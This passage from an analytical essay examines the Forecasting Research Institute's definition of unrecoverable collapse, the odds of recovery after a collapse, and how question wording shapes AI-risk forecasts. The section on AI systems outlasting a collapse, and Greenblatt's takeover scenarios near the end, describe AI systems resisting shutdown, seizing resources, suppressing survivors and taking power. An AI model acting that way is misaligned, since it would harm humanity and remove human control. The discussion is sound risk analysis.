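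However, populations were already small for most of the two-million-year record. On the estimates in the previous section, humans and their ancestors numbered under a million until about 300,000 years ago, and they had neither farming nor medicine. A small population is therefore no reason by itself to reject the upper bound from the genus *Homo*, though the record slightly understates the risk to a single species because the genus survived even when some of its species died out. Damage to the environment is a stronger reason to expect a higher extinction rate. A world of several hundred million farmers could also meet the definition, and it would be much harder to wipe out than early humans or a small group of survivors.

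The first decades would probably be the most dangerous. Luisa Rodriguez, in research for the Forethought Foundation, examined whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. Her worst case leaves 800,000 people, just under FRI's population threshold, with ruined infrastructure and a severe nuclear winter. She considers extinction "fairly unlikely" even in that case, and expects it to become the more likely outcome only somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. That range is still above the usual estimates of the minimum viable population.

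Her main argument is that the survivors would live in many scattered groups. If 8 million people lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group died out would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it would be 45%. The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and she acknowledges that it underestimates the danger if they are not. The assumption is reasonable for a local drought or flood, but not for a disease that travelers carry from group to group or an enemy that searches for survivors.

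Any extra risk at the start adds to the total. A 5% chance of dying out in the first century adds about as much as 50,000 years with a one-in-a-million chance each year.

### Farming a second time

The speed of recovery depends first on food. If survivors fell back to hunting and gathering, their descendants would have to take up farming again, and history suggests that they could. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, including the Middle East, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes, within a few thousand years of each other. In a second study, drafted in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez takes this as evidence that the necessary discoveries are not especially rare. Survivors would also have a large advantage over the first farmers, who had to breed crops from wild grasses over many generations. Domesticated wheat, rice, potatoes and cattle would probably still exist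 somewhere. Rodriguez therefore expects farming to return within years wherever the climate allows it.

The climate condition matters because the early inventions all came after the last ice age ended. Gowdy (2019), in *Our hunter-gatherer future*, argues that farming became possible only because the last 12,000 years combined warmth with a stability that earlier periods lacked. He expects global warming to end that stability and agriculture with it, making our descendants hunter-gatherers again. *Homo sapiens* also lived through the previous warm period, from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, and left no sign of farming, which supports his view. But people then had no domesticated plants and no idea that farming was possible, so they are a poor model for survivors who have both.

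MacAskill is less worried about the climate. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), he finds it hard to see how even severe warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilization. He argues that farming would suffer less in temperate regions than in the tropics, that frozen land further north would thaw, and that richer countries could adapt to the heat. The point about geography would still hold after a collapse, but there might be no rich countries left to adapt.

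When Rodriguez published the draft, more than two years after she stopped working on it, she warned that parts of it were probably wrong and said she had come to consider permanent stagnation somewhat more likely. Her main reason was the possibility of extreme warming that would make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. She notes that temperatures would not return to current levels for hundreds of thousands of years. That is still less than a million years, so warming alone might postpone recovery without preventing it.

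### Books, scrap metal and coal

Survivors would inherit a great deal of written knowledge. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries worldwide, including about 700,000 in countries that have no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed allies. About 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where books could last for centuries. A few simple ideas would help survivors a lot. People who know that germs cause disease can boil water and wash their hands, and people who know about crop rotation can grow more food on the same land.

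Other cases are discouraging. Builders largely lost the Roman technique of making concrete until the nineteenth century, even though the Pantheon still stood in Rome. People in the Torres Islands, in the Pacific, lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes. Rodriguez replies that neither society had anything like modern libraries. But paper decays, so books help most if people can still read and copy them a few centuries after the collapse. If they can't, their descendants may be little better off than the first farmers.

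Survivors could salvage scrap iron from the ruins, along with tools that took centuries to develop, such as precision screws. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators out of car alternators. Ord sees such salvage as a reason to expect recovery to be easier than the first rise of civilization. In *The Precipice*, he argues that reforging old railings is simpler than smelting iron, and that abandoned mines would make coal easier to reach than it was in the eighteenth century.

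In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007), the economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect less from what survives a collapse. Societies grow richer partly by matching different kinds of capital carefully to each other. A tractor, for example, is of little use without diesel, spare parts and a mechanic. If a disaster breaks these connections, productivity falls by more than the share of people or machines destroyed. A collapse that kills half of humanity could therefore reduce world output by much more than half and leave most of the surviving machinery useless.

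Coal is the most disputed resource because it powered the first industrial revolution and people have already mined much of what was easy to reach. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* (2014) is a guide to rebuilding civilization, wrote in *Aeon* that industrializing without coal would be very difficult at best. Rodriguez thinks there is still enough. She cites the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, an open pit that produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850.

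The example shows that the coal exists, but it is weaker evidence that survivors could reach it. The mine's output depends on enormous machines that strip away the rock above the coal, and on railways that carry the coal across a continent. People with shovels might still dig at the exposed edges of an abandoned pit. Charcoal, which Rodriguez also mentions as a substitute, works well on a small scale. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that an acre of woodland could supply about as much heat each year as a ton of coal, so replacing Britain's coal in 1850 would have taken around 50 million acres, nearly the whole country. A society without coal could probably make iron and glass, and water power could run many of its workshops, but it would industrialize more slowly and in fewer places.

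### Whether industry was a lucky accident

Farming began many times but the Industrial Revolution happened only once, which Naudé takes as a sign that industrialization was very unlikely. He borrows a model from the physicist Brandon Carter, in which an outcome requires several "hard steps" that would each normally take much longer than the time available. Naudé counts at least six hard steps for industry, including a large enough population, enough skilled people and a shift toward smaller, better educated families. In this model, the chance of completing *k* steps by time *t* is proportional to *t*ᵏ.

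Rodriguez considers the fact that the industrial revolution happened only once weak evidence that industrialization is unlikely. By the eighteenth century, trade had connected most of the world, so the first industrial revolution spread before a second could begin independently. Some historians also think that Rome and Song China came close to industrializing. Song China had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machinery, and its growth stalled only around the time the dynasty fell. Others think that Britain's combination of cheap coal, high wages and scientific culture was exceptional. Historians have not reached a consensus and may never do so, because they have only one case to study.

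Even if Naudé is right about the six steps, recovery within a million years could still be likely. Suppose the steps are equally hard and together had only a 1% chance of being completed in the 12,000 years since farming began. They would then take about 40,000 years on average, because the chance of completing all six rises steeply with time. If industry had instead depended on one lucky event with the same 1% chance, the average wait would be 1.2 million years. The main threat to recovery would therefore be a single extraordinarily hard step.

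Ending FRI's count may not require industry, since the world economy first passed $1 trillion when nearly everyone still farmed by hand. Even farmers caught in a Malthusian trap, where population growth absorbs every gain in output, could pass the threshold just by growing in number. If FRI measures output at market exchange rates, however, they might need a population too large to feed without modern agriculture.

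### Estimates of the odds

Rodriguez combines much of this evidence into an estimate. She first asks how long industry would take to follow farming if history ran again. Her central guess is 10,000 years on average. Her pessimistic guess is 90,000, on the assumption that the first industrial revolution had only a 10% chance of coming as early as it did. She then estimates how much the remains of our civilization would speed things up:

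| What survivors inherit | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Materials and natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Better health and faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast. Her central estimate of the recovery time is therefore 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic estimate is 1,000 to 33,000 years. Assuming an extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 per year, she puts the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99% across both estimates. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance in her pessimistic case is 32% to 93%.

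Most of the acceleration comes from institutions and values, which she calls very speculative. Without that row, the combined effect ranges from about 0.5 to 9, so recovery could take nearly twice as long as the first time. It isn't obvious that habits such as scientific inquiry and honest government would survive a disaster that killed most people and left the rest fighting over food. But some readers of her draft thought she was far too cautious. One estimated that survivors could rebuild industrial society in about 200 years, because they would know what they were aiming for and have working examples to copy.

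In his chapter on collapse, MacAskill puts the chance of recovery lower, at roughly 95% if survivors have accessible coal and 90% if they don't, which is one of his reasons for leaving coal in the ground. Slow recovery can hardly explain these odds. At an extinction rate of one in a million per year, a 5% chance of never recovering would correspond to an average delay of about 53,000 years, and a 10% chance to about 110,000. The figures make more sense if they include some chance that recovery is impossible.

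The constant-rate formula leaves that possibility out. Let *q* be the probability that something blocks recovery for good, and let *p* be the result of the formula when nothing does. The chance that a collapse is unrecoverable is then

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*.

If *p* is 0.1% and *q* is 1%, the total is 1.1%, eleven times the original result. If *q* is 5%, the total is 5.1%. Once *q* is more than a few percent, the total hardly depends on whether an unobstructed recovery would take one thousand years or five thousand.

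Uncertainty about the speed of recovery has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that recovery takes 1,000 years on average and a 10% chance that it takes 100,000. At an extinction rate of one in a million per year, the chance of an unrecoverable collapse is about 1%, and nine-tenths of that comes from the slow case. The annual chance of recovery may also fall over time as books rot and skills disappear. If it started at 1 in 1,000 and dropped to 1 in 100,000 after the first thousand years, the chance of an unrecoverable collapse would be 3.4%, compared with 0.1% if it stayed at 1 in 1,000.

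An obstacle justifies a high *q* only if it lasts. Coal depletion would last, since new deposits take many millions of years to form, but survivors may be able to do without coal. One commenter on Rodriguez's draft suggested the loss of the grass family, which includes wheat, rice and maize and fed nearly every early civilization outside the Andes. The commenter also suggested a permanent disease that makes dense settlement impossible. Both could last indefinitely, though people might find other crops or develop resistance over thousands of generations. A cultural rejection of technology seems least likely to last, because every group would have to maintain it, and a single group that gave it up could outgrow the rest.

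Even when recovery is impossible, most collapses would end in extinction within a million years. If the risk of extinction were 1 in a million per year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving the full million years. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance would be about 1 in 100,000.

### AI systems that outlast the collapse

Nearly all of this evidence concerns survivors who have only nature and each other to deal with. Survivors would be in roughly that situation if AI caused the collapse indirectly, for example by helping someone design a pathogen, and then stopped working when the power grid failed. But if hostile AI systems were still running, the success of early farmers would be weak evidence that survivors could recover, because early farmers had no opponent that could find their settlements and destroy their workshops.

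An AI system could obstruct humanity's recovery without hating humans. The notes to *What We Owe The Future* summarize an argument, made by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and others, that gathering resources and resisting being turned off are useful to an AI system for a wide range of goals. People who rebuild an industrial civilization would compete for those resources and might eventually build weapons or rival AI systems, which would give the first system a reason to stop them early.

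In the formula, such an AI would push the recovery rate toward zero for as long as it remained in control, which depends on whether it can maintain itself. Today's AI systems run on chips that wear out within years and depend on a worldwide human economy to replace them, so a system like that would not survive long after the collapse it caused. To prevent recovery for longer, an AI would have to run its own mines, power stations and chip factories. With these, it could conceivably prevent recovery for a million years, because it could repair and copy itself indefinitely.

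The extinction rate would also matter. Suppose that an AI's control has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending each year, after which people recover quickly. If the AI ignores the survivors and they die out at the natural rate of one in a million per year, about 1% of such collapses are unrecoverable, much as in the table. If it hunts them or takes over their land, raising the extinction rate to 1 in 1,000 per year, 91% are unrecoverable. Scattered settlements would give less protection than in Rodriguez's calculation, because one AI could threaten all of them.

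An AI might instead keep a small number of people alive, perhaps in a reserve, and prevent their numbers from growing. This is one of the few ways humans could live below FRI's population threshold for a million years. If the yearly chances of extinction and escape were each one in ten million, the reserve would have an 82% chance of lasting the full million years.

A forecaster's view of AI can therefore outweigh every other factor. Someone who believes that a fifth of AI-caused collapses would leave a hostile system in permanent control should give at least a 20% chance that such a collapse is unrecoverable, regardless of how much coal and how many libraries remain. These scenarios would count as extinction instead for a forecaster who thinks that an AI capable of running its own industry would kill everyone.

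The answer also depends on whether the output of AI systems counts as GDP. If it does, a hundred million people living in poverty among hostile machines would be disempowered but not in an unrecoverable collapse, because the machines' economy could easily exceed $1 trillion.

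## Why researchers use numbers, and how the definition changes the forecast

Before anyone makes a forecast, decision analysts try to settle questions like whether machine output counts as GDP. One of their tools is the clairvoyance test, which Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein described in 1975. A question passes the test if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future could answer it without asking what any of the words mean.

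The question "Will AI destroy humanity's long-term potential?" fails the clairvoyant test because a clairvoyant who could describe the next million years in full would still have to ask which futures count as a loss of potential. "Will fewer than one million humans be alive on January 1, 2100?" passes as long as it is clear who is human, because she would only have to count them. FRI's definition comes close to passing. She could look up the population in any year and would know how FRI's panel would vote on whether AI was the cause, but before reporting world GDP she would have to ask whose prices to use and whether to include what machines make for other machines.

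### Disagreements about a word

AI researchers often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in disaster. The question rarely comes with a definition. Suppose that Ana and Ben have identical beliefs about this century:

- a 2% chance that AI causes human extinction
- a 1% chance that AI causes a collapse that never ends
- a 12% chance that people live comfortably but permanently under the control of AI systems
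- a 5% chance that AI causes a war that kills billions, after which the survivors rebuild

Ana counts only the first two as doom and answers 3%. Ben counts all four and answers 20%. They could argue for hours about computer security and the pace of research without finding a fact they disagree on. Two people who both answer 10% can also seem to agree when they don't. If one means extinction and the other means a worldwide surveillance state, they will probably want different policies.

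Vague words for probability cause similar trouble. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although all of them had approved the sentence. FRI guards against both kinds of confusion by asking for a numerical probability of an event that it also defined in numbers.

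### A claim that nobody can check

Nobody who made a forecast in 2023 will live to see whether a collapse lasts a million years, but a definition can give forecasters a shared meaning even if nobody ever scores their answers. The statement "The number of dinosaurs alive at noon exactly 100 million years ago was even" is clear and either true or false, though nobody will ever find out which. Ana and Ben would discover that they agree as soon as they both answered FRI's question, no matter how far away the outcome is.

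Researchers can also rule out a collapse without waiting a million years. If more than a million people are alive on January 1, 2100, and world GDP is above $1 trillion, then no collapse that meets FRI's definition can have begun. Confirming a collapse would take longer, unless humans went extinct.

This asymmetry makes it hard to reward accuracy. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If a forecaster believes that the event has probability *p* and reports *q*, she expects a score of

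*p* × (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*) × *q*².

This is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so she does best by reporting what she believes. But if nobody can collect a prize after an existential catastrophe, only the second term matters to her, and the best report is 0% whatever she believes. A prize paid in 2100 would therefore reward people for ignoring the risk.

Humanity's survival would also be weak evidence about which forecasters had been right. In FRI's 2023 study, the skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12% and the concerned group put it at 20%, so their forecasts imply survival probabilities of 99.88% and 80%. Survival is only about 1.25 times as likely under the skeptics' forecast. Someone who considered the two forecasts equally credible beforehand should afterward give the skeptics' forecast a probability of about 56%.

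### Comparing forecasters without an outcome

FRI has tried other ways of comparing forecasters. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, included 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other risks. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with FRI, the tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about events after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those whose predictions came closest to the others' forecasts got the best scores.

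The hope is that people who understand the evidence and their colleagues' reasoning will also judge the question itself better. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2021, also argued that it encourages people to look for the truth, because the truth is the most natural guess about what other careful forecasters will conclude. The method's weakness is that if everyone shares a mistake, the people who predict that mistake most accurately will score best.

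In the tournament, participants with better reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among all superforecasters and 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth. Among AI experts, the median was 3% overall and 0.24% in the top fifth. If reciprocal scores indicate accuracy over many decades, this is a reason to trust the lower estimates.

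Hadshar reports some evidence that the scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether this extends to long-range ones. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, but they were no better at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so their advantage may come from familiarity.

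Another approach is to look for earlier events that would change people's minds. FRI calls a question about such an event a crux. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe and finds a crux with a 20% chance of a "yes". If the answer is yes, her forecast will drop to 6.2%, and if it is no, her forecast will rise to 29.7%. These numbers are consistent, because

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

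The value of information of a crux measures how much, on average, learning its outcome should change a forecaster's forecast. A shocking event that she considers almost impossible therefore has a low value, because it probably won't happen and her forecast will then barely change.

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used this measure to test a method for writing better forecasting questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and turned the events these people named into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would change their view of extinction from AI. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on public forecasting sites. In a comparison that also included later dates, the best question was about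 large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffective response to them, but it had only about 6% of the value of learning whether AI would cause extinction.

The researchers in the 2023 study looked, with modest success, for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. The best crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant by about 5% on average. Most of that reduction would come from a "no", which would make concerned participants somewhat less worried. Forecasters who agree on what a catastrophe is can therefore still disagree widely for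 a long time, with little prospect of evidence that settles the matter.

### Numbers that look too precise

A forecast of 0.12% is a personal judgment, though it looks like a measurement. One participant called their forecast a very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate, and another considered long-term forecasts of this kind very unreliable. The differences between people also show how rough the numbers are. By the end of the 2023 study, the skeptics' forecasts still ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a factor of 20,000, and the concerned participants' forecasts ranged from 2.4% to 55%.

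A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the outcome will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The brief expresses the answers as Belief, the weight of evidence for the outcome, and Plausibility, which is found by subtracting the weight of evidence against it from 100%. If 10% of the weight supports a catastrophe, 60% counts against it and 30% fits either result, Belief is 10% and Plausibility is 40%. A forecast of 25% could be the midpoint of that range or of a range from 24% to 26%, which would reflect far better evidence.

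The brief's advice is sensible and compatible with a numerical definition. Researchers can define an event exactly and still give its probability as a range, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. The range is only useful if people know which event it refers to. Replacing the range with "a small but real chance" would hide the uncertainty without reducing it, as Kent's colleagues discovered.

Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues found in 2018 that rounding the forecasts in a large geopolitical tournament made them less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. But those questions resolved within months or a few years, and nobody knows whether such precision is informative over 77 years. Precision may not matter for some decisions. One skeptic told FRI that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

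### Other definitions and their results

Other researchers have set the boundaries differently. Greaves notes that the meaning of "existential catastrophe" is not completely clear, and *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the possible causes, says something similar about global catastrophic risks.

In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković deliberately left their definition of a global catastrophe vague. They excluded a disaster that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, included one that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, and did not classify the cases in between. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organization, set the threshold at the death of roughly a tenth of the world's people, or a comparable harm.

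Surveys of AI researchers and AI safety leaders often ask about extinction together with outcomes that people survive. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a similar question.

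| Source | What has to happen | Does it have to last? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses | No | – |
| Global Challenges Foundation | About 10% of people die, or comparable harm | No | – |
| FRI's 2022 tournament, catastrophe | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | No | Superforecasters 2.13%, AI experts 12% |
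| FRI's 2022 tournament, extinction | AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people by 2100 | No | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Under 5,000 people at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause | No | Experts 17% (mean) |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | Yes, a million years for a collapse | Skeptics 0.12%, concerned group 20% |
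| AI Impacts | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Yes, but for no stated time | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| February 2026 survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Yes, but for no stated time | 25% (mean 34%) |

Except where the table gives a mean, the forecasts are medians, the middle answer when all answers are in order.

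The thresholds differ enormously. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, enough to count as a global catastrophe under Bostrom and Ćirković's definition. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive, which is below the Global Challenges Foundation's threshold of 10%. Ten percent of the 2022 population is 800 million people, while FRI's population clause would require the loss of nearly 8 billion.

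FRI's own definitions also differ from each other, and neither is simply stricter. If the population fell to 4,000 in 2080 and then recovered, the 2022 tournament would count that as extinction, but the 2023 study would not count it at all. If 500,000 people survived and the population never grew beyond that, the 2023 study would count it but the 2022 tournament would not.

The last column doesn't isolate the effect of the definitions, because different people answered each question. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave extinction a 3% chance, while the concerned group in 2023 gave existential catastrophe, which includes collapse, a 20% chance. FRI recruited the concerned group because it expected them to answer above 10%, so the difference doesn't show that including collapse raised the forecast. McCaslin and colleagues also interviewed highly concerned experts, whose average was 17% for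 a definition without permanent collapse.

The AI Impacts survey shows how misleading a comparison between groups can be. The median probability of disaster was 5% when the question was about future AI advances in general, but 10% when it was about our inability to control advanced AI systems. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because that inability is only one way AI advances could cause a disaster. However, the researchers put the two questions to different random samples, and the more specific wording may also have brought a vivid story to mind.

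Comparisons are more reliable when the same people answer both questions. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters considered the deaths of a tenth of humanity about 5.6 times as likely as near-extinction, and AI experts considered them 4 times as likely. Hadshar also lists forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, which gave 3.99% for an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people and 1.9% for extinction, a ratio of about 2. In an older survey by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, respondents gave the same 5% chance to superintelligent AI killing a billion people and to it killing everyone, a ratio of 1.

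These ratios reflect different ideas of how an AI catastrophe would unfold. A superintelligence that wants humans out of the way would have little reason to stop after killing the first billion, so the threshold hardly matters to forecasters who picture that scenario. Others picture accidents, wars or engineered diseases, most of which would leave survivors. Some tournament teams argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would gain too little from killing them to justify the effort. For forecasters who agree, a definition that requires near-extinction excludes most of the risk.

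The deadline can matter as much as the severity. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, which it described as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, superforecasters gave extinction a 1% chance by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The experts, who expected the danger to come soon, gave only a slightly higher chance for the later date, 7% compared with 6%.

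Forecasts also depend on which causes are counted. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which introduced the tournament's results, gives median forecasts of catastrophe and extinction from any cause by 2100. Experts gave 20% and 6%, and superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. The February 2026 survey also asked about any cause, so its median of 25% is not strictly a forecast about AI, although most respondents probably had AI in mind. Respondents disagreed about what permanent disempowerment meant, so the clairvoyant would have needed to ask each of them for a definition. Some did not count a future in which AI systems rule but human preferences still shape the world.

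### FRI's 2023 study

The 2023 study is more informative about definitions because the same two groups answered questions about several outcomes. FRI chose the skeptics from participants in the 2022 tournament who had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance and explained their reasons well. Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. For the concerned group, FRI began with recommendations from Open Philanthropy staff, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

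The project ran for about eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls, they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of them into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and developed four longer questions that took about an hour.

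This discussion changed the forecasts very little. The skeptics' median forecast for existential catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected, a development outside the study. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in December 2025.

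Because FRI selected people for their prior views, the gap between the groups does not show how divided experts or forecasters are in general. The more interesting result is how the gap changes with the question:

| Outcome caused by AI | Skeptics | Concerned group | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 |
| Over 60% of humans die within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 | 31 |
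| Any of a wider set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the gap between the groups' forecasts narrows as the outcomes become broader and the period longer. Measured as a ratio, the gap narrows at every step. In percentage points, however, it is wider for the deaths of 60% of humanity than for existential catastrophe, and it is narrower than for existential catastrophe only over the thousand-year period. The difference in percentage points is more useful for multiplying a probability by the number of lives at stake, while the ratio may show more about how differently the groups see the world.

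The skeptics' median rises about eightfold from the first row to the second. A disaster that killed 60% of people would leave about 3.2 billion survivors, far above both of FRI's thresholds unless they were extremely poor. Some skeptics thought AI might cause a major collapse through war, mass death or economic disaster, but that humanity would recover and then either control AI or stop developing it. The million-year condition excludes such a future from their answer to the main question.

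The wider set contains six outcomes:

- people misuse AI to cause extinction
- AI causes extinction intentionally
- AI causes extinction unintentionally
- misuse or misaligned AI reduces the population to less than half of its 2023 level
- human well-being falls below 4 on a ten-point scale because of misuse
- human well-being falls below 4 because of misaligned AI or accidents

Unrecoverable collapse is not on the list by name, but almost any collapse that met FRI's definition would also halve the population. Half of the 2023 population is about four billion people, and even the poorest farming world with that many people would exceed the GDP threshold.

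The last two outcomes need not involve any deaths, and they may explain much of the increase for the skeptics. The skeptics' median forecast for low well-being through misuse was 4% by 2100, twice the concerned group's.

Timing explains much of the rest. The concerned group's medians for the wider set were 35% before 2100, 3% from 2100 to 2200, and 1% from 2200 to 3023. The skeptics' medians for the same periods were 7.6%, 12% and 20%. The groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven skeptics answering "never". A definition with a deadline of 2100 therefore includes nearly all of the danger the concerned group expects and leaves out most of what the skeptics expect.

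### Why subtraction cannot isolate collapse

The survey on long-term outcomes seems to offer a way to work out how much of FRI's 20% comes from collapse and how much from extinction. The concerned group's medians for the three kinds of extinction by 2100 were 0.5%, 12% and 3%, which add up to 15.5%. Subtracting that from 20% leaves 4.5% for collapse. The skeptics' three medians add up to 0.06%, which would leave half of their 0.12% for collapse.

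Neither calculation is valid, because medians of separate outcomes don't add up as one person's probabilities do. Consider three imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Extinction | Unrecoverable collapse | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Second | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Third | 12% | 1% | 13% |
| Median | 2% | 1% | 10% |

Each forecaster's numbers are consistent, yet the medians for extinction and collapse add up to 3% while the median for either is 10%. This happens because the middle forecaster is a different person in each column. Subtracting the extinction median from the median for either would therefore suggest an 8% chance of collapse, when the actual median is 1%.

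In the study, for example, the skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to 39.6%, but their median estimate of the chance that none of the bad outcomes would happen in a thousand years was 70%, which implies only a 30% chance that any would. For the concerned group, the sum happens to be almost right, at 39% compared with 40%.

Means do add up if the same people answer every part under the same rules. In the example they are 5% for extinction, 3.3% for collapse and 8.3% for either. But a single extreme forecast can dominate a mean. In the real study, the skeptics' mean for existential catastrophe was 0.46%, almost four times their median. A better method would be to subtract each person's extinction forecast from their existential catastrophe forecast, then take the median of the differences. Asking about collapse directly would be simplest.

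### A complaint about the focus on extinction

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was the commenter who found the focus on extinction confusing. In his comment on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announcement, he wrote that FRI's definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from an AI takeover. He saw no reason for the economy to collapse in a typical takeover, since AI systems would make it grow enormously. He also expected whoever was in power to keep some humans alive.

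In one of his scenarios, AI systems seize power violently and kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. They leave the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources, which would still support a large population in a vast economy. In another, AI systems gain legal rights, compete in the market, respect most property, and end up with nearly all the wealth and power without violence. Humanity loses control of its future in both cases, but the population stays above one million and world GDP rises, at least if machine output counts.

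Someone who shared his estimate and gave a 40% chance of an existential catastrophe through AI takeover would answer only 10% to FRI's question. FRI used 10% as the threshold when recruiting its concerned group.

Josh Rosenberg, who posts as Jhrosenberg, replied that FRI's advisers on the concerned side had thought that extinction and unrecoverable collapse would cover enough of the relevant issues. He added that the definition seemed to capture a lot of the risk for the concerned participants in this sample. He also cited the question about 60% of humanity dying, which FRI had included as a check. On that question, the gap between the groups remained very large, and the ranking of the cruxes hardly changed, though there was little data on the ranking.

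The reply is a good defense of the study's main finding, that the two groups disagree deeply about deadly outcomes. It is a weaker answer to Greenblatt, because a peaceful takeover would not count as the death of 60% of humanity either. It would also fall outside the wider set, as long as people remained numerous and reasonably satisfied. Only the question about AI displacing humans includes a peaceful takeover, and Rosenberg agreed that this question was highly imperfect, since it also includes futures in which people gladly follow the advice of AI systems that serve them well.

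Rosenberg invited better wording for future studies, and Greenblatt offered some. Under Greenblatt's definition, AI systems are in control when they could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. A bad outcome also requires that either nobody intended them as successors, or the people who appointed them would later think it much better to have kept control or aligned them properly. Greenblatt regretted that the wording had to be so complicated. It is clearer than "doom", but the clairvoyant would still need to know how easy "easily" is, and whose regret counts if the people who appointed the AI systems disagree.

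## Is unrecoverable collapse as bad as extinction?

FRI's question asks for a single probability of extinction or collapse, which is most useful if the two outcomes are about equally bad. The usual argument that a permanent collapse is nearly as bad as extinction has three premises:

1. Most of the value that humanity could ever achieve lies in the far future.
2. A permanent collapse would prevent nearly all of it.
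3. What remains, the lives people lead after the collapse, has little value by comparison.

If these premises hold, both outcomes destroy almost all potential future value. The initial deaths would be terrible but a small part of either loss.

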